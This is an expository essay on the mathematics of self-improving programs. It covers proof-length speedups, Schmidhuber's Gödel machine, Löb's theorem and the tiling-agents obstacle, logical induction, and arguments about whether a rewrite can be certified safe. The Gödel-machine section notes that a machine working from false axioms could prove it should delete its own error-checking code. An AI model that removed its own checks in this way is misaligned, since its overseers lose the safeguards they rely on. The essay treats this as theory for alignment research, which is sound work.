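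New axioms have the same effect. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument for this in 1971, measuring the length of a proof by its number of symbols. Let F be a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic, and let A be a sentence that F can't prove, such as the statement that F is consistent. Suppose some computable function φ limited the saving, so that every theorem of F with a proof of length m in F + A also had a proof of length at most φ(m) in F.

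1. For any sentence B, the system F + A has a short proof of "A or B", since A is an axiom.
2. If F can prove "A or B" at all, it would therefore have a proof below a length that we can calculate. We could try every proof up to that length and so decide whether F proves "A or B".
3. F proves "A or B" exactly when F with the axiom "not A" proves B. So we could decide what this second system proves.
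4. The second system is consistent, because F doesn't prove A, and it contains basic arithmetic. No program can decide what such a system proves, so φ cannot exist.

The argument does not identify a theorem with a dramatically shorter proof. In 1987, the logician George Boolos supplied a specific example. He used a function f on the positive whole numbers with three rules:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
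- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The function f(x, y) equals 2y when x = 1 and 2^y when x = 2, and f(3, 4) is already 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Under two further axioms, the number 1 has a property D, and if any number has D, so does the next. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has D.

An obvious proof counts up from 1, one number at a time, but it would be too long to fit in the universe. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) explain in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* that a first-order proof without cuts, which are roughly the lemmas of formal logic, needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). Allowing cuts does not help, according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), because first-order logic cannot express the lemma the short proof needs.

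In second-order logic, a set can be defined as inductive if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, also the next number. N is then defined to contain whatever belongs to every inductive set. The prover shows that f(1, y) is in N for every y in N, and that if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N, then so is f(x + 1, y). Applying the second result four times gives the statement for x = 5, so f(5, 5) is in N. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has D. The proof is short enough to write down because it uses sets, which do not appear in the problem.

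### The search for the right definition

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to several provers for higher-order logic, none of which could solve it without help. When the researchers added the definition of an inductive set and a second definition stating that f(x, y) belongs to N, three provers found short proofs, the fastest in 13.8 seconds. After they merged the two definitions into one, the same prover needed about 0.3 seconds. The researchers were surprised that the provers found all the necessary lemmas on their own.

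The missing step was the definition. The researchers blame the design of the provers, which largely avoid cuts to keep the search manageable and so exclude many short proofs. They also think a program could learn to propose such definitions, because the same kind of set is worth trying whenever a problem defines a function by recursion, as this one does. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), a person still supplies the definition.

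A program that tried definitions blindly would have little chance of finding a short proof. With 110 pigeonhole variables, there are 23,980 ways to define the first new variable as the conjunction of two old ones or their negations, and Cook's proof needs hundreds of definitions that fit together. Bounded variable addition avoids this problem by looking only where a pattern repeats. People do not find good arguments easily either. The mutilated chessboard had been a standard challenge for more than fifty years when Heule and colleagues found the argument about swapping dominoes in their program's output.

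There is probably no fast method that always finds the definitions needed for a short proof. In the 1990s, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed that if the RSA encryption scheme is secure, no procedure can find an extended-resolution proof for every contradictory set of clauses in time polynomial in the length of the shortest such proof. The result applies to any efficient computation, including any a brain might carry out, but it doesn't rule out methods that find good definitions for many problems people care about.

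## Can a system prove that its own rewrite is an improvement?

A self-modifying system can rewrite its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, whereas a SAT solver that adds a variable changes only the representation of one problem. A bad rewrite may therefore damage the system's ability to notice the mistake. One safeguard is to allow a rewrite only after the system has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on such a design, the Gödel machine, since 2003.

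### How the Gödel machine works

The machine that Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines* starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The initial code also contains axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the whole initial program, including the proof searcher
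- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may behave randomly
- the goal, for example the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, which may alter any part of the machine's code.
2. It tries to derive a "target theorem" from the axioms, which states that running *switchprog* now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
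3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace the learning algorithm, the searcher or both.
4. Otherwise the searcher carries on with other candidates and other proofs.

The proof searcher can add a line to a proof only through six instructions, none of which can produce an invalid step. Computing time needs no separate treatment, because time the machine spends on proofs is time it doesn't spend earning reward.

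A Gödel machine's proof searcher tests programs that write proofs, rather than trying proofs in order of length, because a short program can write a long proof. This method comes from Leonid Levin's universal search, which halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit in its length. A 50-bit program therefore gets about one part in 10^15 of the time. Marcus Hutter had earlier designed problem solvers with a fixed proof searcher, and Schmidhuber says their constant slowdown typically exceeds 10^1000. A Gödel machine can replace a slow searcher, but only after that searcher has found a proof that the replacement helps.

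### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's theorem, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because "leaving the code as it is", the alternative in the target theorem, covers everything the unchanged machine would do later, including any better rewrite it would find.

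For example, suppose the machine would earn 100 units if it never changed, but its searcher would find a rewrite tomorrow that raises the total to 130. A rewrite today that fixes the total at 105 fails the test, because the machine has to compare it with the 130 it would get by waiting. If today's rewrite keeps the searcher running, it may pass, because its value also includes the gains from later rewrites.

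The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever rewrite anything or end up with the best possible program. The theorem also depends on the axioms being true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such an agent must assume arbitrary probabilities for different environments, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If the axioms describe a faulty sensor as perfect, the machine can validly prove that it should delete its error-checking code. The objection is weaker for rewrites whose benefit is purely computational, such as a faster sorting routine.

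Schmidhuber also concedes that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that for some environments and goals it can never prove that any rewrite is an improvement. Suppose a machine with unlimited time could derive a contradiction from its own axioms to win a prize worth more than everything else it could earn. Its initial program spends half its time looking for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine should drop the search and use the time for something else. But to prove this, it would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A machine with limited resources will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

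Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's benefit exists, "humans cannot do much either". That isn't quite right, because people often adopt changes without a proof. A programmer who can't prove that one routine is faster than another can time both.

### Löb's theorem

The target theorem is harder to prove when the new code will keep making decisions based on its own proofs, because the machine must then evaluate decisions that rest on proofs not yet found. One could argue that the new code acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. The second claim is called a reflection principle. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove this principle about its own proofs only for statements it can already prove.

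Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem, and let S be any sentence. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves S, then S", then F proves S. It follows from the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S".
2. Add "not S" to F as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that F does not prove S.
3. F fails to prove S exactly when the enlarged system is consistent. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
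4. By the second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent.
5. So "not S" contradicts F, which means that F proves S.

For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" without also proving the conjecture. If F proved "if F proves S, then S is true" for every sentence S, it would prove every S, including 0 = 1.

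### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for self-modifying systems. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in F that the action leads to its goal, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it could argue:

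1. The successor takes an action only if F proves that the action leads to the goal.
2. If F proves that an action leads to the goal, then it does.
3. So whatever the successor does leads to the goal.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is the reflection principle, which, by Löb's theorem, F can prove only for actions that it already proves will succeed. The agent could check every possible action in advance, but then it would have no use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about a successor whose choices one cannot predict "Vingean reflection", and list it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

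The obstacle affects only some rewrites. If a machine can prove that new code produces the same outputs in fewer steps, it can adopt the code without proving that those outputs are right. It can also delegate a particular action if it first checks the proof for that action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the obstacle arises when the machine grants general permission to act. The paper also points out that a machine cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it already uses, so refusing all rewrites wouldn't give it that certainty.

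The problem isn't confined to agents that use formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three common assumptions about an ideal reasoner's beliefs:

- If it believes A, and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

These three assumptions, together with self-referential sentences, imply Löb's theorem. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that its beliefs are consistent. The paper shows that these logics become inconsistent once the agent can reason about itself, and it proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction. A logic that keeps the self-referential sentences can avoid the contradiction only by giving up one of the three assumptions or the added assumption of truth or consistency.

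### Trusting a weaker successor

An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that relies on a weaker formal system than its own. Let Peano arithmetic have strength 0, and let the system at each higher strength add the reflection principle for the one below it.

An agent of strength 3 can approve a successor of strength 2, because it has an axiom stating that everything provable at strength 2 is true. That successor can approve one of strength 1, which can approve one of strength 0. After these three rewrites, the agent has only Peano arithmetic, and it can rewrite itself again only by accepting a successor with a weaker theory of arithmetic.

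An agent that starts at strength 1,000,000 can rewrite itself a million times, but at one rewrite per second it uses them up in under twelve days. An agent whose axioms cover every finite strength can choose any finite strength for its successor, but the number of remaining rewrites is then fixed. Larger ordinals postpone the end but can't prevent it, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

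With each rewrite, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Strength 3 can prove that strength 2 is consistent, for instance, but strength 2 cannot. The weaker system may also need far longer proofs for theorems that both can prove. The agent might become faster in other ways, but its proof system would keep getting weaker.

### Keeping full strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent in these sequences can prove a justification for activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

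An endless chain of trust has its own danger, which MIRI researchers called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an endless sequence of agents has the goal that one of them eventually presses a button. Each agent can press it or leave the decision to the next, and slightly prefers to leave it. Each also trusts the next one's proofs. The first agent reasons that the second will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, so it can safely wait. The second reasons the same way about the third, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will.

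A deadline removes the paradox. If the goal is to press the button by step 10, the tenth agent can't prove that waiting will achieve it. But many goals have no natural deadline, and adding one changes the goal.

As another solution, *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes extending arithmetic with a predicate for "assertible". Such a system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It can't in general infer that an assertible statement is true, so an agent that uses it must accept assertibility as good enough for action.

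### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but an agent might accept a high probability that its successor will do well. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can assign probabilities to every sentence of a language that includes statements about those probabilities. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does so. It can therefore represent its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not exactly.

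A sentence S that states "the probability of S is less than 1" shows the drawback. If the system gave S a probability below 1, say 0.7, it would be certain that the probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that S is true and would have to give it probability 1. So S has probability 1, which makes S false, and the system is certain of a falsehood. However, the system is also certain that the probability of S is above 0.999, or any other number below 1, so its error about the value is smaller than any amount we could name. A more practical drawback is that no computer can compute this assignment of probabilities.

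*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three others published in 2016, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that a computer can carry out, although very slowly. The algorithm treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Each day, it sets prices so that no trader, meaning a program that runs in polynomial time, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probability it assigns on day n to its axioms leading to no contradiction within, for example, 2^n symbols approaches 1 as n grows. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the algorithm can assign a high probability to consistency without proving it.

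Garrabrant and his co-authors also proved a form of self-trust: such a system, which they call an inductor, comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable without knowing what they will be. Suppose the inductor assigns a 60% chance today to later giving some conjecture a probability above 90%. Its probability today that this will happen and that the conjecture is true should then be at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The inductor satisfies this condition in the limit.

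The guarantee has two weaknesses for an agent that wants to rewrite itself. It applies only in the limit, so it doesn't cover a decision made on any particular day, and early beliefs can be almost anything. It also concerns only the same algorithm's later beliefs, so an agent that replaces the algorithm needs a separate reason to trust the replacement.

### Tiling agents since 2025

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility and don't have to prove that an action will succeed. They follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have committed to before learning what situation they were in.

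A betting problem shows why this matters for self-modification. Someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent that considers only what happens next refuses to pay once it has seen heads. Before the toss, however, it would want to rewrite itself to pay after heads, since that policy earns $45 on average. An updateless agent pays without needing a rewrite.

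Demski and colleagues first prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the environment rewards only outward behaviour. This is because for every self-modifying policy there is an unmodified one that behaves identically. They find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust its later decisions.

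Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose later. It requires five assumptions:

- Modifying oneself to respond in some way is worth exactly as much as responding that way without the modification.
- Each modification changes one response and cannot force further modifications.
- The agent's separate choices do not interfere with one another.
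- The agent knows that it will choose by maximising expected utility.
- It values its later choice at least as highly as the best option it will have.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience* finds that if the agent gets this value slightly wrong, the error carries over without growing. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most 2 units, no modification can look better than the best alternative by more than 2 units. To remove the incentive to self-modify altogether, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, and must do so for all possible modifications together.

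These theorems show that an agent has no reason to change itself, which is useful if the aim is to preserve a safety property, but they don't show that it could recognise a good change. Because the model ignores the time and computation that thinking takes, it gives no value to a rewrite that only makes the agent faster. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and expect that improved versions would also be unrealistic.

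### Can a system certify that its successor is general?

Three preprints from 2026 draw broader conclusions about self-improvement. The earliest, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026), defines artificial general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Its main theorem states that no program can correctly decide, from the description of any given agent, whether that agent is general in this sense. Majumdar infers that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on the agent certifying its own generality or its successor's.

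The proof uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. But the theorem covers all programs, including ones that run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. If a task allows a million steps, we can find out how an agent performs by running it for a million steps.

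In many cases we can also estimate how well an agent does across infinitely many tasks. Suppose an agent counts as general if it succeeds on tasks with a total probability of at least 95%. If we can compute the probability of each task, we can test the agent on a finite set that covers 99.9% of the distribution. Whatever the agent does on the untested tasks, it passes if its successes total 97% and fails if they total only 90%. More tests can settle any case except one where the total is exactly 95%. This method requires that a run can show whether the agent succeeded, but it means that Rice's theorem doesn't establish the general conclusion.

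Even if the theorem were correct as stated, it would rule out only a certifier that gives the right answer for every agent. A Gödel machine doesn't need such a certifier, because it can keep its current code whenever it fails to find a proof. It also has to prove only that the new version is better than the old one, and neither version has to be general. Majumdar agrees that an agent may improve its measured performance, so the preprint doesn't rule out improvement or a guarantee of improvement in particular cases.

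### Can a certificate of safety survive a rewrite?

A preprint from June makes a similar argument about safety. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. The main theorem about rewriting makes these assumptions:

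- Safety depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- The rule leaves the program that never answers unsafe, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Preserving that status is a property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem does apply here.

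The assumption about programs that compute the same function excludes many realistic systems. Two programs may give the same answers but rewrite themselves differently because only one contains a proof searcher. A designer can also choose a rule that accepts a new version only after checking a proof that it is safe. If the proof system is sound, such a rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

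Gumbau Mezquita draws two stronger conclusions that don't follow from the theorem. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will stay safe after its next rewrite. But in the preprint's example, "safe" means answering every input, and the rewrite rule produces a program that answers at most one input, so the next version is never safe. An algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is therefore always right.

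The other conclusion, that only systems that eventually stop changing what they compute can be certified permanently, has a simple counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions. Let a program be safe if it answers every input with a whole number and never answers 13, and let each rewrite add 1 to all its answers. No algorithm can decide for every safe program whether the next version is safe, since it would have to find out whether the program ever answers 12. But a program that always answers 14 becomes one that always answers 15, then 16, and so on. It changes with every rewrite, and we can easily prove that every version is safe.

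The theorem therefore rules out a method that predicts the effect of such a rule on every program. It doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular system, or for systems designed to allow one. It also doesn't rule out improvement, and Gumbau Mezquita says the results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### Choosing a successor without a proof

In October, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, proposed giving up the requirement of proof. They object that a Gödel machine can replace its axioms only with theorems it can derive from them, and can change its goal only if the change is provably better by the old goal. It therefore never goes beyond what its original axioms imply. In their "co-recursive" alternative, a system that meets a question it cannot decide builds a successor that can. The successor must satisfy two conditions:

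- It can still represent the reasoning that its predecessor had validated.
- It settles at least one question that its predecessor could not decide.

Several successors may satisfy both, and Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a successor may introduce new inconsistencies or fail to resolve the original difficulty. They also argue that a fixed architecture can generate only a limited amount of new information, but this doesn't limit how well the architecture can perform a task. The preprint therefore neither rules out improvement nor offers a method that guarantees it.

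A true axiom and a false one can both meet the two conditions. Peano arithmetic can't prove or disprove its own consistency. We can add the axiom that it is consistent or the axiom that it isn't, and either way the new system keeps all the old proofs, settles the question and is itself consistent. But a machine that adopted the false axiom, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, would conclude that a search for a contradiction in it must eventually succeed, and the machine could go on searching forever.

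## Can a program produce something more complex or more capable than itself?

A system might write a better successor even if it cannot prove that the successor is better. Some critics of self-improving AI deny this. They argue that no program can write anything more complex than itself, and conclude that it cannot write anything more intelligent either.

### The argument from complexity

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reviews this argument along with other obstacles to self-improvement. He takes it from Matt Mahoney's 2008 mailing-list post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), *Is there a model for RSI?* Mahoney listed two related objections: a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, and an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

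If the argument worked, it would explain why the learning programs that AI researchers built over several decades improved for a while and then stalled, as Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI*. Many researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that this experience supports them, but asks whether the limit applies to every possible learning machine or only to the ones people had built.

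A more recent version, which the post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and rejects, has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
2. A program that predicts better must be more complex.
3. So a program that improves itself must write a successor more complex than itself.
4. No program can do that.

Step 4 is nearly true, but step 2 is false.

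### What the bound states

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any strings of that length can be printed by a much shorter program. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

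Suppose a program p runs without input and without true randomness. We can print its state after n steps with a program that contains p and the number n, and simulates p for n steps. Therefore

K(state after n steps) ≤ length of p + bits needed to describe n + c,

where c is the length of the simulation instructions. One million is just under 2^20, so it takes 20 bits to write, plus a few to mark where the number ends. If p has 10,000 bits, a million steps therefore add only about 20 bits to the bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Complexity and Intelligence* imagines an artificial evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even that number takes fewer than 150 bits to write.

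A program can produce something slightly more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave an example in a message that McCabe (2008) quotes in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* A machine copies itself repeatedly and adds one to a model number in each copy. The copies are all different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given value, so some copies must be more complex than the original. But the gain is at most about the length of the model number. Mahoney later proved a similar logarithmic bound for sequences of self-improving programs, and Yampolskiy infers that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

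The bound applies to the whole state, and a part can be far more complex than the whole. A short program can print every string of 1,000 bits, yet almost every one of those strings has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because describing it requires specifying which string it is. A closed program can therefore contain things much more complex than itself, but it can't select one of them by a short rule, since the program and the rule together would be a short description of the thing selected.

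### Complexity is not competence

Adding a million random bits to a program makes it far more complex but no more capable. A simpler program can also work better. A commenter on the *Contra Anton* post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and joins them with straight lines, while the other calculates a parabola from the Moon's gravity and the ball's starting position and velocity. The second program needs less data and predicts the path better.

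The argument partly holds if we assume that the original program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must then be at least as long. But we have no reason to expect a program written by people to be the shortest, since it will usually contain redundant code and errors that a successor could remove.

Yampolskiy turns Mahoney's other objection into a proof by contradiction. If a program that cannot solve problem X rewrites itself and the new version solves X, then the rewriting was part of how the original program solved X, so it could solve X all along. This is correct if "can solve" ignores time. But a program that needs a thousand years for each problem of a certain kind might be able to write, in a day, a version that needs an hour. The first problem would then take a day and an hour, and each later one would take an hour. *Complexity and Intelligence*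 also points out that Yampolskiy's reasoning would imply that Einstein's mother was a great physicist.

### What computing time adds

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on whether a program finishes in a second or runs for a billion years. Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly the time needed to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one almost as short.

An object is deep if the shortest program that produces it takes a long time to run. A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because a short program prints the zeros quickly and the shortest program for the tosses just prints a stored copy of them. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and that a fast random process is unlikely to. Deep objects are valuable because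 they store the results of long computations that nobody then has to repeat.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of a game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and that AlphaZero used no human games. Thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips produced megabytes of network weights that play better than any person. Self-play involves random choices, but a deterministic generator with a short seed can supply them. The trained weights then have hardly any more Kolmogorov complexity than the untrained program, which plays Go almost at random. AlphaZero's improvement is therefore compatible with the complexity bound.

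### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does count this kind of gain. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit, and choose the program that minimises

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data with its help.

The data's "epiplexity" is the length of the chosen program, which measures how much structure an observer with limited time can find. The remaining bits, the "time-bounded entropy", measure how much still looks random to that observer.

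Deterministic computation can increase both. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers assume, a program can expand a short seed into a long string that no efficient observer can distinguish from coin tosses. Almost all of that string counts as random, although its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Its epiplexity is close to zero because the observer can't learn anything from it.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to look for structure. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. The researchers trained language models to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 steps.

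| Rule | Behaviour | Progress in training | What looks random | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Rapid, then complete | Little | Little |
| 30 | Chaotic | None | Almost everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Slow and continuing | Some | Much |

A model with too little computing power to apply rule 54 step by step can predict better by learning which moving patterns the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Describing the patterns and their collisions takes a longer program than the rule itself, but, like colour on the chessboard, they are useful because they let the model avoid working through every step. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more computing power and let them work out intermediate rows, the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the models had learned to simulate the rule directly.

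More epiplexity doesn't guarantee more ability. In one experiment, models trained on chess games with the final position given before the moves acquired more structure than models trained with the moves first. After further training, they were clearly better at judging which side had the better position, but only equally good at chess puzzles.

The mathematical results are also modest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but the Kolmogorov bound already allows growth that fast. Their evidence for larger amounts of epiplexity comes from training neural networks and depends on how well those networks learn. They think the epiplexity of a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they have not proved it.

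### Systems that take in data

A system that reads data can also gain Kolmogorov complexity, up to the complexity of what it reads. Mahoney estimates that people have about 10^7 bits of genetic information but can learn about 10^9 bits of knowledge. He concludes that our mental capacity doesn't prevent us from understanding our own code. Yampolskiy is less confident, and notes that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Mahoney's figures don't settle this, because we could have room to store our code without being able to understand it. For example, biologists have sequenced the human genome but still can't explain how it builds a brain.

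A program needs data to learn facts about the world, such as where a planet is. In mathematics, according to *Complexity and Intelligence*, data add little in principle, because a program with no outside input but unlimited time could generate any proof it could have read. But a program with limited time gains a great deal from reading a proof that took someone else years to find.

### Von Neumann's automata

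John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a machine more complicated than itself. His design has three parts. A constructor builds any machine from a description, a copier duplicates the description, and a controller runs the other two and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The assembly reproduces itself when given its own description. If that description also includes an extra component D, the offspring contains D and can pass it on to its own offspring.

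Yampolskiy quotes von Neumann's conclusion that there is a critical size below which synthesis is "degenerative", so machines can build only simpler machines. Above that size, each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Hall writes that von Neumann studied self-reproduction to find a way past this "complexity barrier".

Von Neumann's offspring can exceed its parent in complexity by measures such as the number of working parts or the range of things a machine can do. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't support this conclusion, because the parent already carried the description of D. The parent and that description together are about as complex as the offspring with its copy of that description.

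The design shows that building a better machine is possible once somebody has described it, but it doesn't explain where the description comes from. In living things, random mutations change the description and natural selection keeps the useful changes. Hall argues that evolution would have stalled at single cells if each new structure had only enlarged the space of possibilities. He concludes that evolution must have some method of keeping the search manageable that programs might copy.

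He also cites science, where individuals have limits but the community seems able to keep learning, and concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible. Neither example proves his conclusion. Scientists take in data from experiments, and centuries of progress don't show that progress will never end. But both examples show that a process can keep producing more capable things for a very long time.

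### Two limits on proof

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a limit on what a formal system can prove about complexity. If a system F is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that F cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x, although all but finitely many strings satisfy that inequality.

To see why, consider a program that searches for a proof in F of any statement of the form "K(x) > 3,000" and then prints the string x. Suppose the search instructions and proof checker take 2,000 bits and the number 3,000 takes another 12. If the search succeeded, this 2,012-bit program would print a string that F had proved to need more than 3,000 bits. F could also prove, by tracing the program's steps, that 2,012 bits are enough, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, the search never succeeds. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than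 a few thousand bits.

A system therefore can't prove that its successor has very high Kolmogorov complexity. This hardly hinders self-improvement, since the successor doesn't need high complexity. We can also be practically certain that a string has high complexity without proving it. For example, 10,000 coin tosses will almost always give a string with a complexity above 9,000.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proves that a predictor's complexity limits what it can learn. His predictors read a sequence of bits and guess the next one, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n. This is because, for any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every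 bit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

Together with the complexity bound, this means that a closed program of 10,000 bits cannot, in any realistic time, write a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 20,000. But the sequences that cause this limit take an extremely large number of steps to compute. Legg also proves that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program can compute the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. But to predict the next bit after seeing 100 bits, this predictor runs about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in all.

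Legg then uses an argument like Chaitin's to show that, for n above roughly 1,000, a formal system cannot prove that any specific program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. However, this limit on proof applies only to guarantees that cover every such sequence. A narrower guarantee may still be provable, as Legg's result about the short predictor shows.

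### Tasks without a fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. However large a margin we choose in advance, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by that margin on all but finitely many inputs. If the margin is exponential, for instance, the new program needs at most about t steps where the old one needs 2^t. The new program can be improved by the same margin, and so on forever.

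So for some tasks self-improvement need never reach a final optimum. But Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the faster programs. In 1971 he showed that no mechanical procedure can turn every program for a given function into one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Levin's universal search, which the Gödel machine adapts to look for proofs, gives a more encouraging result for problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. An example is finding the factors of a large number, which we can check by multiplying them. Since every extra bit halves a program's share of the time, if some program of l bits produces a solution and checks it in t steps, universal search finds a solution in about

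2^l × t steps.

On large problems of this kind, no other program can be faster than universal search by more than a constant factor, so Blum's endless improvements don't occur. Universal search is also short, so a program of low complexity can solve any problem of this kind that has a solution.

The main obstacle to universal search is its constant factor. If a 50-bit program would solve a problem in one second, universal search could take about 36 million years. A new definition that shortens the program by ten bits would reduce this to about 35,000 years, plus the time needed to find the definition.

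## What have self-modifying systems achieved by testing changes instead of proving them?

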